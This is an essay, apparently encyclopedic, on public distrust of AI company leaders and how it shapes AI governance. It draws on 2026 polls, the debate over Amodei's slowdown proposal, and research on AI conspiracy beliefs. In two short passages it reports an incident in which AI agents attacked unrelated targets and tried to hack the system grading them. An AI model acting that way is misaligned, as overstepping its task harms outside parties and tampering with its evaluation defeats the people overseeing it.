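# Public distrust of technology elites and the politics of AI governance

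## Technology elites, distrust and political feasibility

Public distrust of the people who run technology companies strongly affects the politics of AI governance (the laws, official bodies and agreements that societies use to try to steer AI). In the United States, 74 percent of adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet lawmakers who want to regulate AI depend on those leaders for warnings, test results and cooperation, because the leaders know more than almost anyone in government about the systems they build.

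Events in September 2026 showed how awkward that dependence can be. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea within nine hours. Replies came just as fast. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", the bending of rules to favor the industry they are meant to restrain. By Tuesday, Olson was reporting in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) that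 hope of quick action had gone, because few people trusted the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

Hardly anyone in this dispute opposed oversight itself. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People disagreed about who should write the rules, who should check that companies obey them, and who would gain. The question is which rules a country can adopt, and which it can keep, if voters want the industry regulated but distrust its experts, and many of them also distrust the government.

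### Who the technology elites are

Sociologists define elites by what they control. Khan, quoted in *Israel's civil society 2023 from protest to aid provision*, defines them as "actors who have vastly disproportionate control over or access to" something that others value. In AI, these resources include chips, capital, scarce research talent, models and the attention of officials. The technology elites are therefore the founders, executives, investors and senior researchers of leading technology companies, and the funders and advisers close to them.

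Defining the technology elite by wealth alone gives a narrower group that is easier to study. In *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) studied the hundred richest people in technology from a 2017 Forbes list. They ran automated text analysis on nearly 50,000 tweets from the thirty who had verified English-language accounts, and on the group's foundation mission statements and pledges to give money away. These billionaires put more weight on merit than ordinary American Twitter users did, and promised to make the world a better place about as often as other very rich people. They were inconsistent on democracy. The researchers' explanation is that they sincerely support democratic ideals, but their money lets them bypass democratic processes, often without realizing it. Tweets are weak evidence of anyone's private views, and the data stop in early 2019, two years before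 Anthropic existed. Still, the idea that someone can be both sincere and disproportionately powerful is useful for understanding the reactions to Amodei.

A list of the richest people would miss many of those whom critics of AI companies have in mind. Olson describes safety research organizations that employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of the companies' models and take money from funders worried about human extinction. One is METR, which evaluates AI models and has been suggested by Anthropic as an outside inspector. Skeptics in the industry respond by listing financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Those ties can become a political problem even if nobody at METR is a billionaire or has done anything wrong.

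The technology elite is also badly divided, and much of the loudest distrust in September came from one part of it and was aimed at another. Sacks, Bill Gurley and Gavin Baker, who all objected to the September proposals, are investors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also resisted a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

### Four attitudes that polls run together

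In November 2026 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they consider the leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). A person can answer "not at all" for at least four reasons, and the answer doesn't show which one applies. The Quinnipiac question about trust has the same limitation.

**Distrust of competence** is doubt that the companies can control what they build, whatever they intend. One example is the 2026 OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. According to Amodei, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that was grading them. Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, conceded that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. People can lose confidence in AI companies because of such incidents without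 thinking badly of anyone who works there.

**Distrust of motives** is doubt that the companies will put the public's interest ahead of their own. It doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and that every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit the company. Amodei had offered to give outside evaluators desks and employee-like access, and Karpf asks who would pay them. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic engineers beside them earn for similar skills, he argues, they will eventually apply to Anthropic for a job. If they earn the same, the money comes from people with a stake in the company.

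An **anti-elite attitude** is the broader belief that a small powerful group runs things for itself and against ordinary people. Baker came close to it when he wrote, in a post that Olson quotes, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." But he also thought Amodei sincere, and as a prominent technology investor he is not an obvious representative of ordinary people. A clearer example would be a voter who objects to Anthropic, a federal AI agency and the professors advising that agency, all for the same reason. That voter would see a transfer of power from a company to a regulator as a transfer between two groups of insiders.

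A **conspiracy belief** is the belief that a group with harmful aims is secretly directing an event or development. The AI version is that the companies' safety warnings are a plot to raise their share prices or get smaller competitors banned. Alexander (2026) collects evidence against it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably permanent. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear for commercial purposes. It does little to answer Karpf's complaint, since a man who has worried about AI since 2013 can still prefer regulation that suits his company.

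Psychologists distinguish belief in a particular plot from conspiracy mentality, a person's general readiness to explain events by secret plots. *Conspiracy Mentality* treats that readiness as a fairly stable personality trait. It overlaps with anti-elite attitudes but is distinct from them. *Populist attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories* reports a moderate correlation between conspiracy beliefs and populist attitudes, which include anti-elitism. Populists want politics to follow the will of the people, whereas people high in conspiracy mentality tend to think they have noticed what their fellow citizens have missed, according to *Conspiracy Mentality Predicts Public Opposition to Foreign Trade*. A poll showing that most Americans distrust AI executives therefore doesn't measure how many believe in a plot.

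### Where suspicion ends and conspiracy belief begins

Most scholars do not use falsity to distinguish conspiracy theories from reasonable suspicion. *How conspiracy theories are defined* (Nefes, Martínez Escobar and González-Albo, 2026) compares 107 academic definitions. Intention appears in 84 percent of them, a coalition of actors in 75 percent and secrecy in 72 percent. Harmful intent appears in only 36 percent, though it matters a good deal in politics because few people campaign against a plot they think is benevolent. Under about nine in ten definitions, a conspiracy theory can be well or badly reasoned, and its truth depends on the evidence. Douglas and Sutton, in a definition quoted in *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs*, add that a single conspiracy theory may be true, but that such theories as a class are more prone to falsity than other beliefs.

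Accusations against AI companies differ in the evidence they need. Karpf's argument doesn't depend on secrecy or coordination. It rests on salaries, a planned share sale and the history of self-regulation, all of which a reader can check, and Karpf can name a remedy, which is inspectors backed by government authority and heavy fines. The claim that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to get a favorable law goes further and needs evidence of hidden intent. The claim that the companies, the safety groups and sympathetic officials staged the alarm together adds a secret agreement among many people, and the burden of proof grows with each person involved. Sacks's post offered both kinds of explanation, "regulatory capture" and "an election-season psyop", as alternatives in the same sentence.

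Officials benefit from distinguishing these attitudes because they call for different responses. Public testing and incident reports address doubts about competence, while doubts about motives call for inspectors whom the company does not pay and cannot dismiss. Neither measure is likely to reassure a voter who sees the inspectors as more insiders, and a committed conspiracy believer may take a clean report as evidence that the inspectors are involved. Officials who dismiss all distrust as conspiracy thinking also dismiss criticisms that better design could address.

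### What makes a policy feasible

The philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith begin *Political Feasibility* with the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. In their account, feasibility depends on who is acting, what they are trying to do and the historical moment they are in. They also distinguish a categorical test from a comparative one. The comparative test is more useful for AI policy, since very little is strictly impossible and the question is usually which of two rules has the better chance.

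A safety policy must clear four hurdles, the first of which is getting on the agenda. That takes some salience, meaning that voters must care about the issue when they judge politicians, not just have an opinion when polled. AI had reached that point by September 2026. Berkowitz describes legislators begging House Speaker Mike Johnson, 51 days before the midterm elections, to keep the chamber in session and act.

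Then the policy has to be adopted as a statute, an agency rule or a presidential order. After that, somebody has to enforce it, which takes staff, access and penalties. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. Finally, the policy has to survive the next election. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo than an order, and harder still once companies, agencies or voters rely on it.

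Distrust can block a policy, push it through or change its design at any of these hurdles, and the embedded evaluators illustrate all three. Sacks and Gurley argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could lock in their lead, and an official who accepts that argument will oppose the whole plan. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. If so, public hostility had already influenced the companies before any vote. Someone who likes the idea of inspectors but doubts METR's independence can ask for inspectors employed by the government. Olson found people with Washington ties already thinking of setting up rival evaluation groups.

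### Four policies and who can stop them

**Licensing** requires a company to get official permission before it trains or releases certain AI models. It goes further than a duty to test a model and publish the results, because an official can refuse permission. Rivals of the leading companies and advocates of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, worry about who could afford to comply.

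**Compute controls** are rules on who may buy, own or use large numbers of AI chips, or build the data centers that house them. They range from national limits on chip exports to a county refusing a building permit. People who support one kind of control may not care about another. For example, a voter who opposes a data center because of rising electricity bills may not be concerned about chip exports to China.

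In a **lab-government partnership**, AI companies and a state share testing, information, money, ownership or decisions. These partnerships range from letting government scientists examine a model before release to giving the state a stake in the company. They combine two parties, each of which many Americans distrust.

An **agreed slowdown** is a commitment by companies or countries to limit how fast they improve their models, with some means of checking one another. Amodei's September plan started with evaluators inside each company, moved to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ended with an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei insisted that pacing did not mean halting, so his plan differs from Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier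 Essay* (2026), a November sequel added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

In the United States, either Congress or the president can stop these policies. Leaders in either chamber of Congress can decline to schedule a vote, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The president can veto a bill, tell agencies to act slowly, or refuse to negotiate with other countries, which would rule out any slowdown meant to include China. Within days of Amodei's essay, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed President Trump's pushback among the main obstacles.

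States can pass their own rules when the federal government doesn't act, unless Congress preempts them with a national law that overrides state rules on the same subject. They can also withhold land, power connections and tax breaks from data centers. Courts can throw out an agency's rule if Congress never gave the agency that power, and can find that competitors who agree to slow development together have broken antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Local voters elect the councils that decide where data centers go, and in some places vote on the question themselves, but they have no direct say over a licensing law.

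The companies have no formal veto. ABC News notes that they could slow down without anyone's permission, but competition gives each of them a reason to wait for the others. If a large developer refuses to join a slowdown, the rest have a reason to abandon it, and Zuckerberg's resistance suggests Meta might refuse.

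## How much the public distrusts AI companies and their leaders

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, only 3 percent of American adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 percent had some, 29 percent had "not so much", and 45 percent had none at all. Because most of the 74 percent who distrust these leaders chose the harshest answer, they are probably harder to win over than one would guess from the combined figure.

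Quinnipiac also asked people to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Only 9 percent opposed mandatory independent safety standards. Asked which danger concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. "Humans" could mean criminals and foreign armies as well as executives, but the result suggests that many people worry at least as much about who controls AI as about the technology itself.

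Other pollsters have also found low trust, though not always as low. In a November survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, 33 percent of adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for the other groups Pew asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that 4 percent had a great deal of confidence and 29 percent had a fair amount.

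Questions about companies give similar results. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it doesn't measure trust in OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. A February survey in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covered developing AI as well as using it, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to do both responsibly. Most respondents expressed distrust in all four surveys, but the size of the majority varies by about 15 points with the wording, the date and the people or firms in question.

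### Worry rose in 2023, but distrust was already there

Pew has the longest run of comparable figures, though they measure worry about AI, not trust in the industry. Its surveys ask whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, as reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

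| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the overall rise came between December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and August 2023. Pew used a different wording in 2021, when it described AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks (Pew Research Center, 2026). The change in wording can't explain the rise, because the 2021 and 2022 results are nearly identical and the wording stayed the same after 2022. For the 2026 figures, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in late June, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

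Trust in companies has moved much less. Pew found that 59 percent lacked confidence in them in both 2024 and 2026. In Gallup's polling, the share who trusted businesses with AI rose slowly for two years to 31 percent in 2025, then fell to 27 percent, still somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Both series show that the industry was unpopular well before its leaders called for a slowdown, but they began after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show what happened to trust during the surge of worry in early 2023.

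An older Fox News question suggests a bigger change over a longer period. In 2019, 58 percent of registered voters considered big government the greater threat to the country's future, and 35 percent chose Big Tech. By June 2026, 52 percent chose Big Tech and 47 percent big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). The 2026 poll surveyed 1,002 voters, with a margin of error of three points on each figure, so Big Tech's five-point lead could be chance, though the 17-point rise in its share is too large to be. Big Tech also includes social networks, online shops and phone makers, so AI is only one of the reasons voters may have turned against it.

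Opinion about AI itself can shift within weeks. In September 2026, 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51 percent unfavorably; by early October the split was 46 to 45, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Republicans went from an almost even split to a 15-point favorable margin in the weeks after President Trump hosted technology executives and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. Quinnipiac published its 74 percent figure on September 30, after several weeks of warnings about rogue AI agents. Some of that distrust may have been temporary, but Pew's November figure suggests that most of it lasted.

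Views on regulation look steadier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same 1,241 people in late winter and early summer of 2026. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Opinion shifted greatly against local data centers in the same interviews, so the survey could detect a real change.

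Americans also worry about AI more than people in many of the 24 other countries compared in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In June 2025, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. People in less concerned countries may expect more economic benefit from AI or trust their regulators more, so their lower concern doesn't necessarily mean they think better of AI companies.

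### Party, age and experience with AI

In 2024, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to distrust AI companies. Pew found that 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in them, counting independents who lean toward each party. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats.

Views of the government changed more. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the Republican share fell from 70 to 61. Trump succeeded Biden as president between the two surveys, and supporters of both parties tend to think better of a government their own side runs. Partisanship may also explain the new gap over companies, since several technology leaders moved closer to Trump in those years. Musk, for example, has a net favorability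 of plus 31 among Republicans and minus 20 among all Americans in the Navigator survey.

Republican goodwill toward the industry may not last. Gallup found that Republicans were still the group most likely to trust businesses with AI in 2026, but the share who did had fallen from 41 to 35 percent in a year, the largest drop of any political group. In a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A Republican official who sides with the AI companies therefore still faces a skeptical electorate, though a less skeptical one than a Democrat would.

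Young adults' views of the AI industry have worsened fastest. Gallup found that among people aged 18 to 29, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. In the Pew table, their concern about AI has risen 16 points since 2024, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen nine points. Worry about jobs is probably part of the reason. In Pew's June survey, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier.

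Yet younger voters are less keen on regulation than older ones. In a May 2026 Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, 69 percent of those under 30 considered it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84 percent of those 65 and over (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). 66 percent of the youngest voters and 88 percent of the oldest said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Some young people may doubt that federal rules would save the jobs they are worried about. A campaign for regulation can't assume that young people will be its most enthusiastic supporters because they are the most distrustful.

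People who use AI a lot are much more hopeful about it than people who don't. In Annenberg's summer survey of 1,320 adults, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. The two groups differ much less on regulation, with 63 percent of heavy users and 71 percent of non-users saying the government had done too little. These results give companies little reason to expect that their customers will side with them against regulation.

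### Government, parties and scientists as overseers

The public also doubts that the government can regulate AI. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent doubted the government's ability to regulate it effectively, more than the 59 percent who doubted companies' ability to develop and use it responsibly. Similarly, Fox News (2026) found that 63 percent of 1,005 registered voters polled in January lacked confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly, a figure that has barely changed since 2023.

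The public has little trust in the political parties on AI either. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better equipped to handle AI. They spoke to Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who is frustrated that President Trump opposes AI regulation but doesn't expect Democrats to do better. "Anyone back in Washington is weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves," Stewart said.

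In Pew's published figures, 67 percent of American adults doubt the government and 59 percent doubt companies. Assuming the same people answered both questions, at least 26 percent must doubt both, because the two groups add up to 126 percent, and at most 59 percent can, because the overlap can't exceed the smaller group. If the answers were unrelated, about 40 percent would doubt both. The true share is probably higher, and could be a majority, because people who distrust one institution often distrust others.

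The same arithmetic gives a range of 39 to 65 percent for Democrats and 14 to 53 percent for Republicans. Double distrust may therefore be more common among Democrats now, but much of theirs is recent and could fade under a Democratic president. This matters for policies meant to last, since Democrats who distrust an agency because Trump appoints its head may view it quite differently in 2029, and so may Republicans.

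By contrast, most Americans trust scientists to act in the public's best interests, though fewer do than before the COVID-19 pandemic (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans’ confidence in scientists*). When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, asked who should determine how it develops, the leading answers were international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth. These results favor oversight by a body of independent scientists, provided that the public sees them as independent. But many of the people best qualified to inspect a frontier model have worked for the companies that build them, and a question about scientists in general doesn't measure whether voters would trust a former OpenAI engineer.

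When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 61 percent chose some part of government and 28 percent chose the technology industry (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The industry was the most common single answer only because support for government was split among state governments (26 percent), Congress (24 percent) and the president (11 percent).

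Balara's May survey is harder to reconcile with widespread distrust. In it, 54 percent wanted the industry to have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than the 51 percent who said the same of the federal government. But "responsibility" is ambiguous. Some voters may have meant that companies should make the rules, and others that companies should clean up the problems they cause. People could also assign responsibility to both the industry and the government, and many must have done so. The result fits a system in which companies carry out safety work and the government checks it, but it doesn't show that voters would accept self-regulation.

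### Famous names and unknown ones

Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies as a group, as did YouGov in November. Most respondents can't be judging all of these leaders, because they don't know who they all are. In Navigator's October survey, 83 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei and 65 percent with Sam Altman, a few weeks after both had made front-page news by supporting a slowdown. Musk and Zuckerberg are far better known and far more widely disliked, with 56 percent viewing Musk unfavorably and 53 percent Zuckerberg, compared with 22 percent for Altman and 12 percent for Amodei.

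Much of that difference disappears among people who have an opinion. Of those who rated each man, about 61 percent viewed Musk unfavorably, compared with 63 percent for Altman, 66 percent for Zuckerberg and 67 percent for Amodei. Fewer than one in five respondents rated Amodei, and they probably follow the news more closely than most. Still, Altman and Amodei seem to have lower overall disapproval ratings because fewer people know them, not because the people who do know them like them more.

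A question about AI leaders in general measures something close to a stereotype. Some people will picture Musk, whose politics and car company are better known than his AI models, and others will picture a generic billionaire. An executive would have to become known to escape the stereotype, and Navigator's polling gives no evidence that fame would help. The public has a more specific complaint about the companies. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 76 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll thought companies were not open enough about how they use AI. Companies can address that complaint even if their chief executives remain unpopular.

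### What an "unsure" answer changes

Pollsters who let people say they are unsure often get smaller majorities, but the effect is uneven. AP-NORC and Navigator asked about President Trump's handling of AI within about a week of each other. Approval was almost the same, at 31 and 33 percent, but disapproval was 67 percent in the AP-NORC survey and 52 percent in Navigator's, where about 15 percent gave neither answer. Navigator is a progressive polling group with no obvious reason to favor Trump, so the most likely explanation is that some people lean against his AI policy when pressed but would otherwise say they have no view.

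Uncertainty had a different effect on answers about the speed of AI development. In Pew's February survey, 16 percent were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC survey gave an opinion. Yet the share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same, at 63 percent for Pew and 64 percent for AP-NORC. The share who thought the pace was about right differed more, at 19 percent for Pew and 27 percent for AP-NORC. The comparison is rough because the surveys were seven months apart, but people seem to already believe that AI is moving too fast, rather than saying so only because a pollster pressed them for an answer.

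### Who paid for the poll

Quinnipiac University (2026) says it pays for all its own polls. Fox News hires a Democratic and a Republican polling firm to run its surveys jointly. Many other AI polls come from groups that want stricter rules, and those groups' opponents dismiss the results for that reason.

Advocacy groups' polls don't always find more support for AI regulation than independent polls, although it's reasonable to suspect they would. In October 2025, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Seventy-six percent said yes, 12 percent said no and 12 percent were unsure (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). Quinnipiac's independent poll found that 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even though its question mentioned a downside. Excluding people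 without an opinion narrows the gap to 86 percent against 91. The comparison can't isolate the effect of sponsorship, because proving a system safe is a stricter requirement than meeting a standard and public alarm grew in the year between the polls. But it does show that advocates didn't manufacture the support for safety requirements.

Advocates have more influence over a poll's results when they choose which policies to test and how to present the alternatives. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative the institute offered. This is useful evidence about those comparisons, but it doesn't show how the standards would fare against options the institute left out.

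Question format affects measured support most for a pause in AI development. The Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds of adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 30 percent chose to stop development until its safety can be evaluated. Part of the gap may come from the year between the surveys or from the different tests of safety. But the institute also found that nearly three-quarters favored slow, heavily regulated development, so many of its respondents must have supported both policies. Quinnipiac made people choose the option closest to their own view, and 47 percent preferred slowing down. For a legislator, the institute's figure is more useful for estimating how many voters would accept a pause, and Quinnipiac's for estimating how many would choose one over a slowdown.

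## Conspiracy beliefs about AI, and when such beliefs have changed laws

General trust polls don't show how many people believe in a secret plot behind AI, so psychologists have tried to measure that belief directly. So far they have used small online samples, and a well-informed critic of the industry would say yes to some of their questions. Their work is therefore better evidence of what pushes people toward conspiracy beliefs about AI than of how many people hold them.

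### What makes AI look like part of a plot

Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, divided AI conspiracy theories into two kinds. In one, powerful people use AI for harmful ends such as tracking citizens. In the other, AI itself is the plotter and may eventually control humanity. In four studies with 1,897 participants, they tested whether AI's autonomy and interdependence encourage such beliefs. Autonomy is how far a system can operate without human instructions. Interdependence is their term for how closely the AI's interests match those of its users. It would be high for a navigation app that picks the fastest route and low for one that sends drivers past paying advertisers.

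The first study was a survey in which 300 Americans rated ten accusations, five against humans and five against AI, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). One accusation against humans was that governments and corporations use AI to monitor individuals constantly, violating their privacy rights. One against AI was that it intentionally gathers information about people to monitor and control humanity. The average rating was 3.2, on the disagreeing side of the midpoint of 4.

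People who saw AI as more autonomous believed more of these statements, with a correlation of 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who thought AI's interests matched those of humans believed fewer (−0.19). How intelligent they thought AI was and how easy they found its decisions to understand made no difference. The last result suggests that companies may not reduce suspicion by explaining their models better.

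A survey can't show whether seeing AI as autonomous leads people to suspect a plot, since people who already suspect one may see AI as more autonomous for that reason. The researchers therefore ran three experiments. In the first, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, a fictional AI that recommends products in a shopping app. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said that ShopWise needed instructions from users or worked without them, and whether it served the users' interests or the developers'. Participants then rated five conspiracy statements about ShopWise. The second experiment repeated this with ChatBanker, a bank's fictional chatbot, and the third used a revised version of ShopWise in both the United States and China. The table gives the average belief score for each description.

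| Experiment | People | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, US | 400 | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| Banking chatbot, US | 400 | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| Shopping app, US and China | 797 | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Greater autonomy and conflicting interests both raised conspiracy belief in every experiment. But all the averages were below 4, so the descriptions mostly made people disagree less firmly rather than convincing them. The effects were modest, with autonomy accounting for roughly 3 to 9 percent of the variation in belief and conflicting interests for 3 to 6 percent. The two-country figure for conflicting interests overstates their importance in American politics, because they accounted for 14 percent of the variation among Chinese participants but only about 1 percent among Americans. Americans had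 higher conspiracy scores overall, which the researchers link to Americans' greater concern about privacy.

Zhao and colleagues think the explanation is a feeling of threat. An AI that acts alone, or for somebody else's benefit, seems dangerous to society, and people who feel threatened look for someone to blame. In the survey, fear for society helped to explain both relationships, while fear for oneself did not. In the experiments, fear for society explained only the effect of autonomy in the shopping study and only the effect of conflicting interests in the banking study. It explained both effects in the two-country study and when the researchers pooled all their data. However, the researchers randomly assigned people to descriptions of an app, not to feelings of threat, so some participants may have felt threatened because they had already come to suspect a plot.

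If these results carry over from imaginary apps to real politics, they are bad news for the industry. Better public relations would not change the fact that AI companies now sell agents that work for hours without instructions and have investors who expect a return.

### The trouble with questions that are partly true

Governments and companies do use AI to watch people. Police forces run facial recognition on crowds, and advertisers build profiles of internet users from their clicks. The surveillance statement in the first study mentions neither secrecy nor a plan, so a privacy lawyer could strongly agree with it without believing in a conspiracy. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, say that well-documented misuses of data, such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, are one reason many people at least wonder whether others use algorithms for sinister purposes.

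Mixing well-founded statements with far-fetched ones makes a person's total score hard to interpret. If the lawyer gives 6 to the five statements about humans and 2 to the five about AI, the lawyer's average is 4, the same as for someone who half-believes all ten. No cut-off on such a scale would separate conspiracy believers from people who follow the news.

The researchers have a reasonable defense. Scores on the two halves of the scale correlated at 0.78, so people who suspected governments and corporations usually suspected AI itself too, even though the evidence for a plot by AI is much weaker. They also found that a single underlying factor described the answers adequately, though one of their three measures of fit was poor. However, a high correlation shows only that the same people tend to score high on both halves, and everyone could still agree more with the half that has more truth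 in it.

The experiments have a related problem. Some participants read that ShopWise put its developers' interests ahead of theirs, and the researchers acknowledge that their descriptions of an autonomous AI raised the possibility of privacy invasion. The researchers then asked participants whether governments or corporations used the app to collect personal information to control society. Participants who agreed slightly more after reading such a description may have been making a sensible inference, at least about the data collection. The scale is good enough to compare groups that read different descriptions, but to count believers, researchers would need to ask about documented practices separately from undocumented claims.

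The statements that cast AI as the plotter may also become harder to classify. In the 2026 OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Nobody has shown that the agents wanted to control humanity, but the belief that AI can act against human wishes now has some basis in a real event.

### Conspiracy-minded people and AI

Stein and colleagues asked whether people with a conspiracy mentality, who readily explain all sorts of events by secret plots, also dislike AI. They surveyed 298 American workers on Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated five general statements rather than claims about AI plots, for example that many important things happen which the public never hears about. They also answered twelve questions about what they thought of AI, how they felt about it and how they meant to behave toward it.

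More conspiracy-minded people tended to like AI less, with a correlation of −0.22. The relationship was just as strong after the researchers accounted for age, gender and eight other personality traits, including neuroticism and narcissism. People one standard deviation more conspiracy-minded rated AI about 0.18 points lower on a five-point scale. Including conspiracy mentality raised the explained share of variation in attitudes toward AI by four percentage points, to 14 percent.

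The relationship is real but small, so most of the variation in attitudes to AI must have other causes. Agreeableness, a trait that includes a readiness to trust others, was a slightly stronger predictor, with more agreeable people tending to like AI more. The sample was also two-thirds male and mildly positive about AI overall, unlike the American public of 2026. And the study measured attitudes to the technology rather than to the companies that build it or the bodies that regulate it. Someone who thinks a secret group runs the world might dislike AI companies much more than AI, or might distrust an AI regulator most of all.

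The researchers recommend openness from companies, but warn that it can backfire with committed conspiracy theorists.

### How common these beliefs are

No nationally representative survey appears to have measured how many people hold conspiracy beliefs about AI. Neither research team can supply the figure, since both recruited volunteers online. The best available guide is polling of Americans on other alleged plots. In *Have Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Increased Over Time?*, Uscinski, Enders, Klofstad and colleagues (2022) collected earlier poll results and asked the questions again, mostly in 2020 and 2021.

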